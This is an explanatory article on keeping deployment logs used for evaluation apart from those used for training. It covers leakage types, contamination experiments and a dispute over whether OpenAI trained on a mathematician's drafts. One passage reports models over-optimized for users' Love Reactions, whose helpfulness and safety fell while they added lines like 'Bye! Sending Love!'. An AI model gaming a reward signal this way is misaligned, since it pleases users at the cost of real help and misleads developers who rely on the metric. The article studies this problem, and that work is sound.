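# Keeping deployment logs used for evaluation separate from deployment logs used for training

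## What deployment logs are used for, and how a test can leak into training

A deployment log is a stored record of real use of an AI model. It includes the prompts people send, the model's responses, any calls the model makes to outside tools, users' ratings, and metadata such as the user and the time. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling tools) train new models on these logs and also build tests from them. A model usually does better on conversations it was trained on than on new ones, so using the same conversations, or the same users' judgments, for both training and testing can make a model look better or safer than it will be in use. Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage.

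### What one record contains

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant to draft a complaint about a broken kettle. The assistant looks up the order with a tool and writes a draft. The customer rewrites half of it and clicks thumbs down.

Sentry, which makes software-monitoring tools, explains how to export logged conversations in its tutorial *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*. Each exported row contains a conversation ID, the full text of the first user message and the final response, and the names of the agents and tools involved. It also lists the cost and the number of model calls, tool calls, tool errors and tokens (the word fragments that models process). A separate command retrieves the conversation turn by turn. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, has fields for the conversation ID and the agent's version, so developers can tell which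 version produced an answer. Developers who use Google's Gemini models can add thumbs ratings and written comments to their logs, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*.

### Five uses of the same record

The most direct use is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on example answers for it to imitate. The customer's rewritten complaint can be one of these examples. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats each edit in deployment logs as three kinds of feedback at once. The edited text is an answer to imitate, comparing it with the draft shows which version the user preferred, and the distance between the two can be used as a reward.

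The thumbs-down can go into a reward model, a model trained on human preferences whose scores steer the training of another model. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one for *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* on a million examples from the company's chatbot, each labeled by whether the user had answered the response with a heart emoji, a "Love Reaction". Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so the team raised the share of positive examples to 10%. In *WildReward* (2026), reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learn from ordinary user conversations, without explicit clicks or preference pairs from paid annotators, and perform as well as conventional reward models or better.

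Safety teams also use logs to train classifiers, separate models that label content as harmful or harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), on OpenAI's moderation system, describes how an early classifier scored 500,000 samples of live traffic per round so that the developers could pick the most useful ones for labelling. About 40% of the samples chosen this way contained something undesirable, compared with 3.4% of random samples. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may train models for its Safeguards team on conversations flagged for safety review. The kettle complaint could also be used to train a classifier, since classifiers need harmless examples too.

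To build a test, a developer can take a logged conversation up to a chosen user message, called the conversation prefix, and have a new model write the next reply. A grader, often another model, then checks the reply for faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ChatGPT traffic. Developers want tests made from real traffic because handwritten or deliberately difficult prompts cover only a narrow part of what users do and are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Models can also recognize many handwritten prompts as tests, as *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out, but they seldom recognize replayed traffic as a test.

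Monitoring is the fifth use. After a release, Williams and colleagues run the same graders on the new model's live conversations and compare the observed failure rates with the predicted ones. Monitoring does not itself train the model, but a developer who finds a cluster of bad refund letters will want to fine-tune on corrected versions of them, which would turn monitoring records into training data.

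Users' settings and data law can rule out some of these uses for a given record. For example, under the data-protection rule of purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one.

### Tools that make tests and training sets from one store

Developer platforms make it very easy to use the same logs for both training and evaluation. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI stored completions & distillation (preview)* documents an older feature, tied to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, in which the developer captures conversations in one store and filters them. A "Distill" button then turns the selection into a fine-tuning file, and an "Evaluate" button turns it into a test file. If the developer does not change the filter between the two clicks, the test consists of the training data. The developer cannot open or download either file, so cannot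 compare them line by line to check for overlap.

On Microsoft's newer platform, Foundry, evaluation and fine-tuning datasets still come from the same production traces, which are step-by-step logs of an agent's runs. *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)* describes a dialog that curates these traces "for evaluation or fine-tuning", with a setting to choose between the two. The service uses MinHash, which finds similar texts by comparing short fingerprints of them, to keep near-identical prompts from dominating a dataset. This only removes duplicates within a dataset. The guide gives no step for comparing a new test set with an earlier fine-tuning set from the same agent, so the developer has to keep their date ranges apart by hand.

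Other products differ mainly in whether they emphasize training or evaluation. OpenPipe lets developers import recorded requests directly into training datasets, while Databricks' *Building MLflow evaluation datasets* shows how to add selected traces from a list to an evaluation dataset. Google's *Logs and datasets* suggests saving logs as "challenge sets" to guide improvements and as evaluation sets to compare models. If developers choose to share these datasets, Google may use them to "inform the training and evaluation of future models and services".

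OpenAI offered an early version of the whole cycle on one platform. Its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced stored production data "to evaluate and fine-tune models". OpenAI is now phasing that product out. According to its *Deprecations*, the evaluation platform will shut down on November 30, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. Google and Microsoft still use this design.

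These tools let a developer keep the two sets separate, but the developer has to track which logs belong in each set. A small team with a few thousand conversations has a strong incentive to use all of them for both training and evaluation.

### Why a test needs unseen data

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its answers to the training examples. Some of what the model learns is general, such as how refund letters work, and some is specific to the examples, such as the right answer to one customer's complaint about a kettle. Both raise the model's score on a test that uses the same examples, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement is general. Only the general part will help with next month's customers, who will have different complaints.

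For this reason a developer needs a held-out log set, meaning logged conversations reserved for testing and barred from every training use. Even a conversation that never entered fine-tuning may still have shaped the reward model, and through it the final model. Each stage also has its own training cutoff, the date after which no data entered it, and the cutoffs for pretraining (the first, broad stage of training), fine-tuning and reward-model data can be many months apart. Developers often build a held-out log set with a time split, in which they may train on any records from before a certain date but test only on later ones. That date must fall after the latest of the cutoffs.

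### Four kinds of leakage

*Item overlap* means that the same conversation, or a near-duplicate of it, appears in both the training data and the test. A near-duplicate differs from another record only in wording or small details, so learning one helps with the other. Item overlap occurs when the kettle complaint is exported once for fine-tuning and once for evaluation, or when one of the two exports instead contains a complaint about a broken toaster that follows the same template. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for one stage of training, although the Olmo team had filtered for test items and reported ZebraLogic scores. The team has since fixed the error.

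*Source overlap* means that training and testing use different records from the same source, such as one product or one group of users. For example, in OpenAI's 2022 moderation work, the developers picked training examples from live traffic and drew a validation set of about 5,500 samples from the same traffic. This is reasonable and even desirable for a classifier that will filter that traffic, but the score is misleading as evidence about other users or another product. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy did not change on a related set of detective puzzles, which suggests that such gains can be narrow, but the comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on those puzzles.

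*Shared signal* means that the same kind of judgment, such as a thumbs-up, is both the training reward and the test score, even if no conversation appears in both. Han and colleagues use their reward model in both roles. Across ten model versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love Reactions in live trials, but Meta had not directly optimized any of those versions for Love Reactions. When the team did so, the version with the heaviest weight on the signal drew 28% more Love Reactions from users, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When pushed too far, this training also taught models to end their replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". A test based on Love Reactions would count all of this as progress, even on new conversations with new users. Han and colleagues therefore advise against using the score alone to approve a release.

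*Selection leakage* happens when a developer repeatedly uses test results to choose between models, which makes the winning score too high even if no one trained on a test item. Suppose twenty candidate models all fail on exactly 1% of real traffic, and each is tested on 10,000 prompts. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best-looking candidate will show a failure rate of around 0.8%, but about 1% on a fresh test. Selection leakage can also happen without fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Working with evals* recommends running a test, analyzing the results and then improving the prompt. This is sound engineering, but after thirty rounds the prompt has been tuned to the test set.

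Deleting duplicates can fix item overlap but not the other three kinds of leakage. Source overlap requires logs from different users, products or dates, and shared signal requires a second, independent judgment. Selection leakage requires a test set that no one has used for selection.

Even for item overlap, filtering is only a partial fix, because the usual filters look for matching strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs of training and test items that posed the same problem in different words, and ran published filtering methods on them, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All of them together removed about 11% for one set of programming problems and 0.6% for another. These were benchmark problems, and the results may differ for chat logs, but users do ask for the same thing in many different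 ways. Some developers of log-based tests still take precautions. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) uses a moderation test of 1,500 examples from a live safety workload. The researchers separated the test from the stored examples that their system consults and removed duplicates between the two.

### How far overlap can move a failure rate

The effect of item overlap on a score is simple arithmetic. Let s be the share of test items that the model has already learned from. Then:

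measured rate = s × (rate on seen items) + (1 − s) × (rate on unseen items)

Suppose a safety test has 10,000 logged prompts, and the developer also trained the model on 40% of them. The model fails on 0.1% of the prompts it was trained on and 1% of the others, which makes 4 failures among 4,000 prompts and 60 among 6,000. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.64%, while the rate on new traffic is 1%.

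The measured rate is lower than the unseen rate by s × (unseen rate − seen rate), here 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36 percentage points. This error does not depend on the number of prompts. A test with a million prompts and the same overlap would still give 0.64%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure. The error can also reverse a comparison between models. An older model that fails on 0.8% of all traffic and was never trained on these prompts will score 0.8% and look worse than the new model, although the older model is safer.

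A developer who knows which prompts the model has seen can drop them and get the correct failure rate, which is 60 in the remaining 6,000, or 1%. Usually the developer knows only some of them. If 1,000 of the seen prompts are exact copies and 3,000 are reworded versions that help the model just as much, a text-matching filter removes only the copies and leaves 63 failures in 9,000 prompts. The measured rate rises from 0.64% to 0.70%, and the developer may believe the test is clean.

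The formula also assumes that the unseen prompts are representative of new traffic. Source overlap undermines this assumption. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on half of ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other. Suppose something similar happened in the safety test, and the failure rate on the 6,000 unseen prompts fell to 0.8% while customers of a newly launched product still met failures 1% of the time. The measured rate would be 0.52%. Dropping every seen prompt would raise it to 0.8%, still below the 1% that the new customers experience.

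## User sessions as training data: benchmark questions in 2023 and the Navier–Stokes dispute of 2026

To correct a test score for overlap with training data, a developer needs to know which test items the model has already seen. This is hard when users enter the items into the product. Someone types a test question or an unpublished proof into a chatbot, the developer later trains on the conversation, and nobody connects that conversation to a newer model's success on the same problem. In 2023 many researchers sent benchmark questions to OpenAI this way. In September 2026 a mathematician asked whether OpenAI had trained a model on his unpublished drafts before it solved a famous problem close to his own work.

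### Benchmark questions typed into ChatGPT

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, usually with known answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers tested it by pasting benchmark questions into the chat window. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much benchmark data had reached OpenAI through such tests. They call the problem "indirect data leaking" because the data reaches the developer through use of the model rather than through web pages collected for pretraining. Even a benchmark written after ChatGPT's release, or never put online, can leak this way.

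The team searched academic databases and conference proceedings and found 255 papers that appeared between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They excluded opinion pieces and papers without an evaluation, which left 212. For each of these they recorded the datasets, the number of examples, and whether the researchers had used ChatGPT's website or the API, which lets software send requests to a model.

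Whether a paper counted as a leak depended on whether its researchers had used the ChatGPT website or the API. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the company to train on content from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, but not on content from the API or its business products. OpenAI did not open the ChatGPT API until March 1, 2023, so most early testers had to use the website. Researchers' use of the website fell quickly after that date, but some teams kept using it until September, often because it was free. For the few papers that used both, Balloccu and colleagues used earlier drafts or the researchers' disclosures to work out how much data had gone through the website.

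By this rule, 90 of the 212 papers (about 42%) had exposed benchmark data. Researchers on these papers had sent ChatGPT more than 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets in total. Some had also sent the correct answers, either as worked examples in the prompt or so that ChatGPT could grade other answers against them.

The total of 4.7 million is a rough estimate. When a paper did not mention taking a sample, the team assumed it had used the whole dataset, which may inflate the count. Pasting in a whole dataset by hand would take very long, but many of the papers mention using unofficial programs for automating the website, which appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. Where several papers had used different amounts of the same dataset, the team counted only the largest, which lowers the total. The total also omits the trial prompts that researchers typed in before their reported experiments,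 because the team could not see them.

It is also unclear how many of these examples were test questions. About 5.6%, or roughly 260,000, came from parts of datasets that the papers identified as test or development sets (a development set is for checking a model while building it). Almost 94% came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole.

### Exposure and proven training

These figures measure exposure, meaning that OpenAI received the data under terms that allowed training. A conversation could affect a later score only if the user had not opted out, OpenAI had selected the conversation for a training set and kept it through filtering, and the model under test had trained on that set. Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the research teams had opted out, though a paper might well not mention it. They could not check the remaining steps, which took place inside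 OpenAI.

They do cite some indirect evidence. One earlier study found that, after updates, ChatGPT did better on benchmarks that researchers had already run through it. Another found that fine-tuning a model on text from the relevant field, together with written instructions, improves its performance even without the correct answers. Benchmark questions pasted into ChatGPT have this form, since researchers usually explain the task. This makes it plausible that leaked questions would help a model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. An updated model may also do better on an old benchmark because it is a better model overall. Measuring the gain from seen items requires experiments in which researchers control the training data.

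A team that pastes a brand-new benchmark into ChatGPT gets an uncontaminated result, because the model answers before anyone can train on the questions. If another team later runs the same benchmark on a newer version of ChatGPT, its result is in doubt, because that version may have been trained on the questions. A comparison with an open model whose developers never received the questions could then be unfair.

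OpenAI could try to filter benchmark questions out of its logs, but Balloccu and colleagues doubt that this would work at scale. The questions are surrounded by instructions and sometimes cut short. Researchers testing a model's robustness also reword them, so the wording no longer matches the published text.

Outsiders are in a worse position. They can ask a model to reproduce benchmark items, but this detects only near-verbatim memorization, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. Some commercial models also have filters that block output resembling their training text.

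### Default settings in 2026

OpenAI still has different training defaults for individual and business users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals enter into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded in July that OpenAI does not train on data from the API or from the business, enterprise, healthcare and education versions of ChatGPT unless the customer opts in. For the API, this default applies to data sent after March 1, 2023.

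OpenAI does not train by default on benchmark questions that a researcher runs through its API today. A researcher who pastes the same questions into a personal account has to change a setting to keep them out of training. Whether OpenAI could train on a Codex session depends on the account, because people can use Codex either as individuals or under their employer's agreement with OpenAI.

### A proof found during an evaluation

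On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The dispute is about the data the model was trained on before it found the proof.

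OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 it heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and decided to evaluate the model on all the open ones. Groups of AI agents worked on each problem, with tools for running code and a cached copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, roughly 10,000 agents working together found the proof. The model was still in training throughout, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version when one became available.

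OpenAI later realized that the rumors concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two had spent almost a year collaborating privately on related problems, making heavy use of Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that on August 15 they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents found a different result, an Euler blowup without any outside force.

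Buckmaster had put drafts from the whole project into Codex. When OpenAI staff told him about their Navier–Stokes proof on September 6, he asked whether they had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. By his account, they told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. In his public statement he wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used", and added that he was not accusing anyone.

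A truthful denial that anyone looked up a user's drafts does not settle whether a model was trained on them. An agent that looks up the drafts has to open them while it works on the problem, and a company can search its access logs for this. A model that was trained on the drafts can use whatever it learned from them without opening any file, so that search would not detect it.

### OpenAI's two statements

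OpenAI wrote in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its public release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It could not rule out that training on "de-identified data" (data with names and other identifying details removed) from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

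OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. This statement too is about access to the data, and The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that such a denial is narrower than a claim that user data played no part in training.

The next evening OpenAI made a stronger claim. In a statement to the New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months had affected the model, through training or otherwise.

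Both statements can be true, because the later one covers less. It goes back only to about July 9, two months before September 9. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough and the weeks in which the pair wrote it up, so it probably contains the most valuable drafts, but it leaves out most of a project that had lasted almost a year. The later statement also concerns only Buckmaster's prompts in Codex, while the announcement referred to both mathematicians and to OpenAI's products in general. For the earlier months, OpenAI's public position is still that it cannot rule out a contribution.

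In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not explain how it knows this. The two-month limit suggests that it was relying on a training cutoff. If the model's training data included no user conversations from after early July, later prompts could not have affected the model. If Buckmaster had opted out of training from the start, OpenAI could have ruled out the whole year. This is an inference from the wording, and OpenAI may have had another reason for choosing two months.

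### Comparing the proofs

Without training records, people on both sides argued from the mathematics. Buckmaster wrote that hearing the word "forced" was a red flag, because he knew of almost nobody else approaching the problem with a smooth outside force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means and denied that the pair's work had influenced the proofs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this.

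The similarity is weak evidence that the model trained on the drafts. The official description of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI assigned versions with and without the force to separate groups of agents. Agents could therefore arrive at a forced flow just by working on their assigned version. The general approach also predated both projects. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed it, and OpenAI's paper refers to their research. Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from the same work.

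Differences between the proofs are not much better as evidence. A model could learn a useful technique from a draft about one equation and apply it to another in a proof that looks quite different. Developers who train on user conversations hope for this kind of transfer, since they want the model to get better at new problems.

A correct proof, unlike a benchmark score, remains valid whatever the model trained on. However, OpenAI also presented the result as evidence of its models' progress. Finding the proof from published research alone would show more ability than finding it after training on two specialists' unpublished partial solutions. If the model trained on those solutions, the proof is weaker evidence that it can solve other open problems, for which no such drafts exist.

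The usual check for leaked test items would not help either. The statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has been public since 2000, so finding it in the training data would not be evidence of a leak. A partial solution to a related problem might have given the model an advantage, but a filter that looks for test questions is not designed to flag one.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has raised the same concern as Buckmaster. According to The Indian Express, Thom asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations had informed an earlier OpenAI result in mathematics. An OpenAI researcher told him "that did not happen", but Thom said the reply did not make clear whether OpenAI had trained on the conversations. Willison asks what companies mean in practice when they say they use data to improve their models. He wonders how likely it is that, if someone partly solves a Millennium problem with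 ChatGPT's help, a later model trained on that work will help someone else finish first.

### Records that could have settled the question

Popular AI found no evidence that the model had trained on the pair's private work, but it also found that outsiders have no way to audit where a closed model's ideas come from. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's effort began. If OpenAI has kept ordinary records, an investigator could use them to answer much of the narrower question of whether the model trained on the pair's work.

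The easiest first step would be for OpenAI to state the date of the newest user conversation in each stage of training, including the data behind any reward model. It would do this for every version of the model that the agents used between September 1 and 5. It would also do this for any other model whose outputs it used in training, because a model that had learned from the drafts could pass on some of what it learned in the examples it wrote. The date training began, August 28, is not enough, since a run that starts in August can use conversations from any earlier month.

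If the newest conversation in all of this data was from before the two mathematicians began their project, the investigation could end without anyone reading the conversations. If the newest one was from early July, this would confirm OpenAI's later statement, and only the earlier months would remain in question.

The investigator would next check whether the account allowed training during those months. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. He has said that he pays for his group's AI tools from his own research funds, which is possible with either kind of account. The account record would have to give the training setting on each date, because users can change it. It would still show only what OpenAI was permitted to do, since a faulty export program might have copied sessions from an account that had opted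 out.

If the account did allow training, the investigator would need to trace individual sessions into the training data. This requires that any program copying a session into a dataset log the session's ID and the dataset version, and that each training run have a list of the dataset versions it used. The investigator could then search every dataset on those lists for the IDs of Buckmaster's sessions.

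Finding a session's ID in the lists would show that the model had trained on that session. Not finding it is convincing only if the lists are complete and unchanged. To make later changes detectable, a developer can compute a cryptographic hash of each list, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit it with an outside party at the time of training. An auditor can later check the lists against these codes. This would not require the company to publish its training data or the mathematicians to publish their drafts.

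Such a trace can prove that a session had no direct influence, but not that it made a difference, because even if the drafts were in the training data, the model might have found the proof without them. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the drafts and repeat the effort, and it told reporters that the original effort would have cost a customer $15 million. A developer therefore has good reason to keep records that can show a session was never used, since a dispute over the influence of a session that was used may never be resolved.

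### How removing identifiers breaks the trace

De-identification makes this kind of trace much harder. Suppose a mathematician pastes a draft into a coding assistant on May 10, from an account that allows training. Ten days later, a program copies the session into a fine-tuning dataset. It deletes the account number and session ID, replaces people's names with placeholders, and cuts the session into six shorter training examples. Readers of the dataset will have trouble telling who wrote the draft, which is the purpose of de-identification.

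In September the mathematician asks whether the company trained on the draft. The company cannot search the dataset by account because it no longer contains account numbers. It can search for sentences from the draft, and a match would settle the matter. The lack of a match would prove little, since the program may have altered or shortened the text, or another model may have rewritten it as an exercise. Text matching is as weak here as it was in Spiesberger and colleagues' tests on benchmark questions. If the search finds nothing, the company's most accurate answer may be that it cannot rule out having trained on the draft.

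Removing a name from a proof leaves the method intact, and The Indian Express notes that de-identified data may still contain the underlying ideas. A model could still learn most of what it could have learned from the original data, even though de-identification removes the details an investigator would search for.

OpenAI has not published exactly how it de-identifies conversations, but an unrelated incident gives some indication. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that the company's agents had uploaded some ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting services. OpenAI said that it had already separated the images from the users' accounts and run them through a privacy filter, and that they came from accounts that allowed the use of their data to improve models. A company can evidently keep a record of consent for a set of data after cutting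 the link to individual users. If OpenAI handles Codex sessions the same way, it may have no direct way to get from Buckmaster's account to a training example.

A developer could likewise label each batch of data with the product it came from, the users' consent setting and the dates of the oldest and newest conversations. In a large batch, these labels would not identify anyone, but they would be enough to rule out any session from outside those dates or from an account with a different product or consent setting. In Buckmaster's case, the labels could confirm what OpenAI said about the last two months. If his account allowed training, they could not show whether his earlier sessions were used, because they would not distinguish his sessions from other users'.

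For such cases a developer would have to keep some link to the individual session. It could turn each session ID into a code with a secret key and attach the code to every training example from that session. Someone who reads the dataset cannot trace the code back to the user, but an auditor who holds the key can compute the codes for Buckmaster's sessions and check whether they appear. This method weakens privacy somewhat, since anyone who obtained both the key and the original session IDs could link the examples to people again. The developer would also have to keep the codes for as long as someone might dispute a result, which could be years after the user has deleted the conversation.

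## Experiments on memorized test items

Training records can show that a model was trained on a test item, but not how much this raised the model's score. To measure the effect, researchers deliberately add test items to one model's training data and compare its score with that of a model trained without them.

### Copies of a math test in pretraining

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small language models on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which consists of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. The team trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, then had each model attempt the test problems.

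Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. At that level, the copies come to about 140 million tokens, which is roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's. Larger models benefited more from any given number of copies, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training data.

The team also measured loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the correct solution text. They used the clean models to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of computing power could reach without the test set. Almost all the models trained on a single copy of the test set had a lower loss than this estimate. The estimate assumes that a trend among very small models continues indefinitely, but the result suggests that a leak can change a model well before it affects the test score.

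Schaeffer and colleagues tested what the contaminated models had learned by changing either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. Scores fell to the level of the clean models, almost zero. These models were far too small to solve competition problems, so they could only rely on memorized solutions. Larger models can apply more of what they learn to new problems. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a puzzle collection, it also improved on the other half. A large model's score may therefore stay high on reworded items even though the model trained on the originals.

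Contaminated models were also unusually sensitive to temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

A memorized solution is one particular string of tokens, and each random choice is a chance to stray from it. If a model stays on the memorized text 99% of the time at each token, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. In practice models become more certain as they get further into a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula:

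loss at token t ≈ E + A / t^α

E is the permanent uncertainty, A is the size of the part that fades, and α is how fast it fades. If E is above zero, the chance of finishing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the model's uncertainty falls so quickly that it can recite even very long solutions. Between these extremes, it can recite short solutions but eventually departs from the text in long ones. Raising the temperature has roughly the same effect as dividing α by the temperature, so a model that recites a solution perfectly at a low temperature can fail to recite it at a higher one.

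### How later training hides or revives a leak

Training on more fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for up to 16 times as long on new data, clean models got better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies and raised it for those trained on more. The loss apparently rose because the models were forgetting the memorized solutions. If a score falls after fine-tuning, a developer might therefore mistake the loss of memorized answers for a decline in the model's ability.

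The effect of leaked test items on scores can also return after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated models, they mixed five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (grade-school math) and MBPP (short programming tasks) into the first 2 billion tokens. These models' scores spiked and then fell back almost to those of the clean models. They then trained both groups on the benchmarks' official training problems, which contained no test items, and the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case and by as much as 4.

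Gaps this small could partly reflect chance differences between training runs, which the study's error bars don't include. Still, a developer who checks for leaks only after pretraining could miss one that matters in the finished model. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. But after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, they also did somewhat better on related tests that had not leaked, so part of their advantage was real skill.

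### Leaks during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Logs more often enter training at later stages such as fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and a developer may train on them several times. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) leaked test items into the fine-tuning data of CodeT5+, a code model, to measure how this affected its apparent ability to detect security vulnerabilities. They used three public datasets and held out 20% of each as a test set. For each dataset, they trained a baseline model on clean data and five more models with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set added to the training data.

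The models were scored by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of vulnerabilities a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Leaking 20% of the test set into the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as the leak grew, as the overlap formula predicts. If F1 behaved like a simple average, the gain from the 20% leak would mean the models scored 0.4 to 0.55 higher on items they had trained on than on new ones.

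Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared leaks of test questions at two stages of training in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They added half the questions from each of six math and science benchmarks to supervised fine-tuning, to reinforcement learning, or to both. The table gives the average percentage of problems the models solved on the first try.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
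|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Fine-tuning with leaked items | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with leaked items | 39.7 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning with leaked items, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6 | 41.7 |

Leaking the questions into fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points and Llama's by 7.4. Leaking them into reinforcement learning made no clear difference for Qwen and raised Llama's score by about 2 points. One likely reason is that fine-tuning gave the models full written solutions to imitate, while reinforcement learning gave them only the question and a reward for their own attempts. The reinforcement learning was also brief, and longer training on the same questions could have a larger effect. Models given clean reinforcement learning after a leak still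 scored 5 to 6 points higher than models trained only on clean data.

In deployment logs, an edited reply used as a model answer is therefore probably riskier than a prompt used only for practice. Evidence on logs used as preferences, such as thumbs ratings, is harder to compare because researchers have measured memorization instead of test scores.

### Preference data and reward models

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google (2024) followed training examples through each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with that model's scores. They counted an example as memorized if the final model, given the start of the example, completed the rest almost word for word and a control model that was not trained on it did not.

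Most examples that the model had memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized after reinforcement learning. The final model rarely memorized examples used only to train the reward model, since it received only scores and never saw their text. Training directly on the preferences, as some developers do instead of using a reward model, made memorization more likely.

Pappu and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy, so they tested for recitation, and that test would miss any influence that passes through the reward model's scores. The reward model does learn from the exact pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of two preference datasets, so that each pair of replies was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for 5. For the vast majority of pairs, models that had trained on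 the pair ranked it correctly more often than models that had not. The difference was small for most pairs, because the models that had not seen them also ranked them well.

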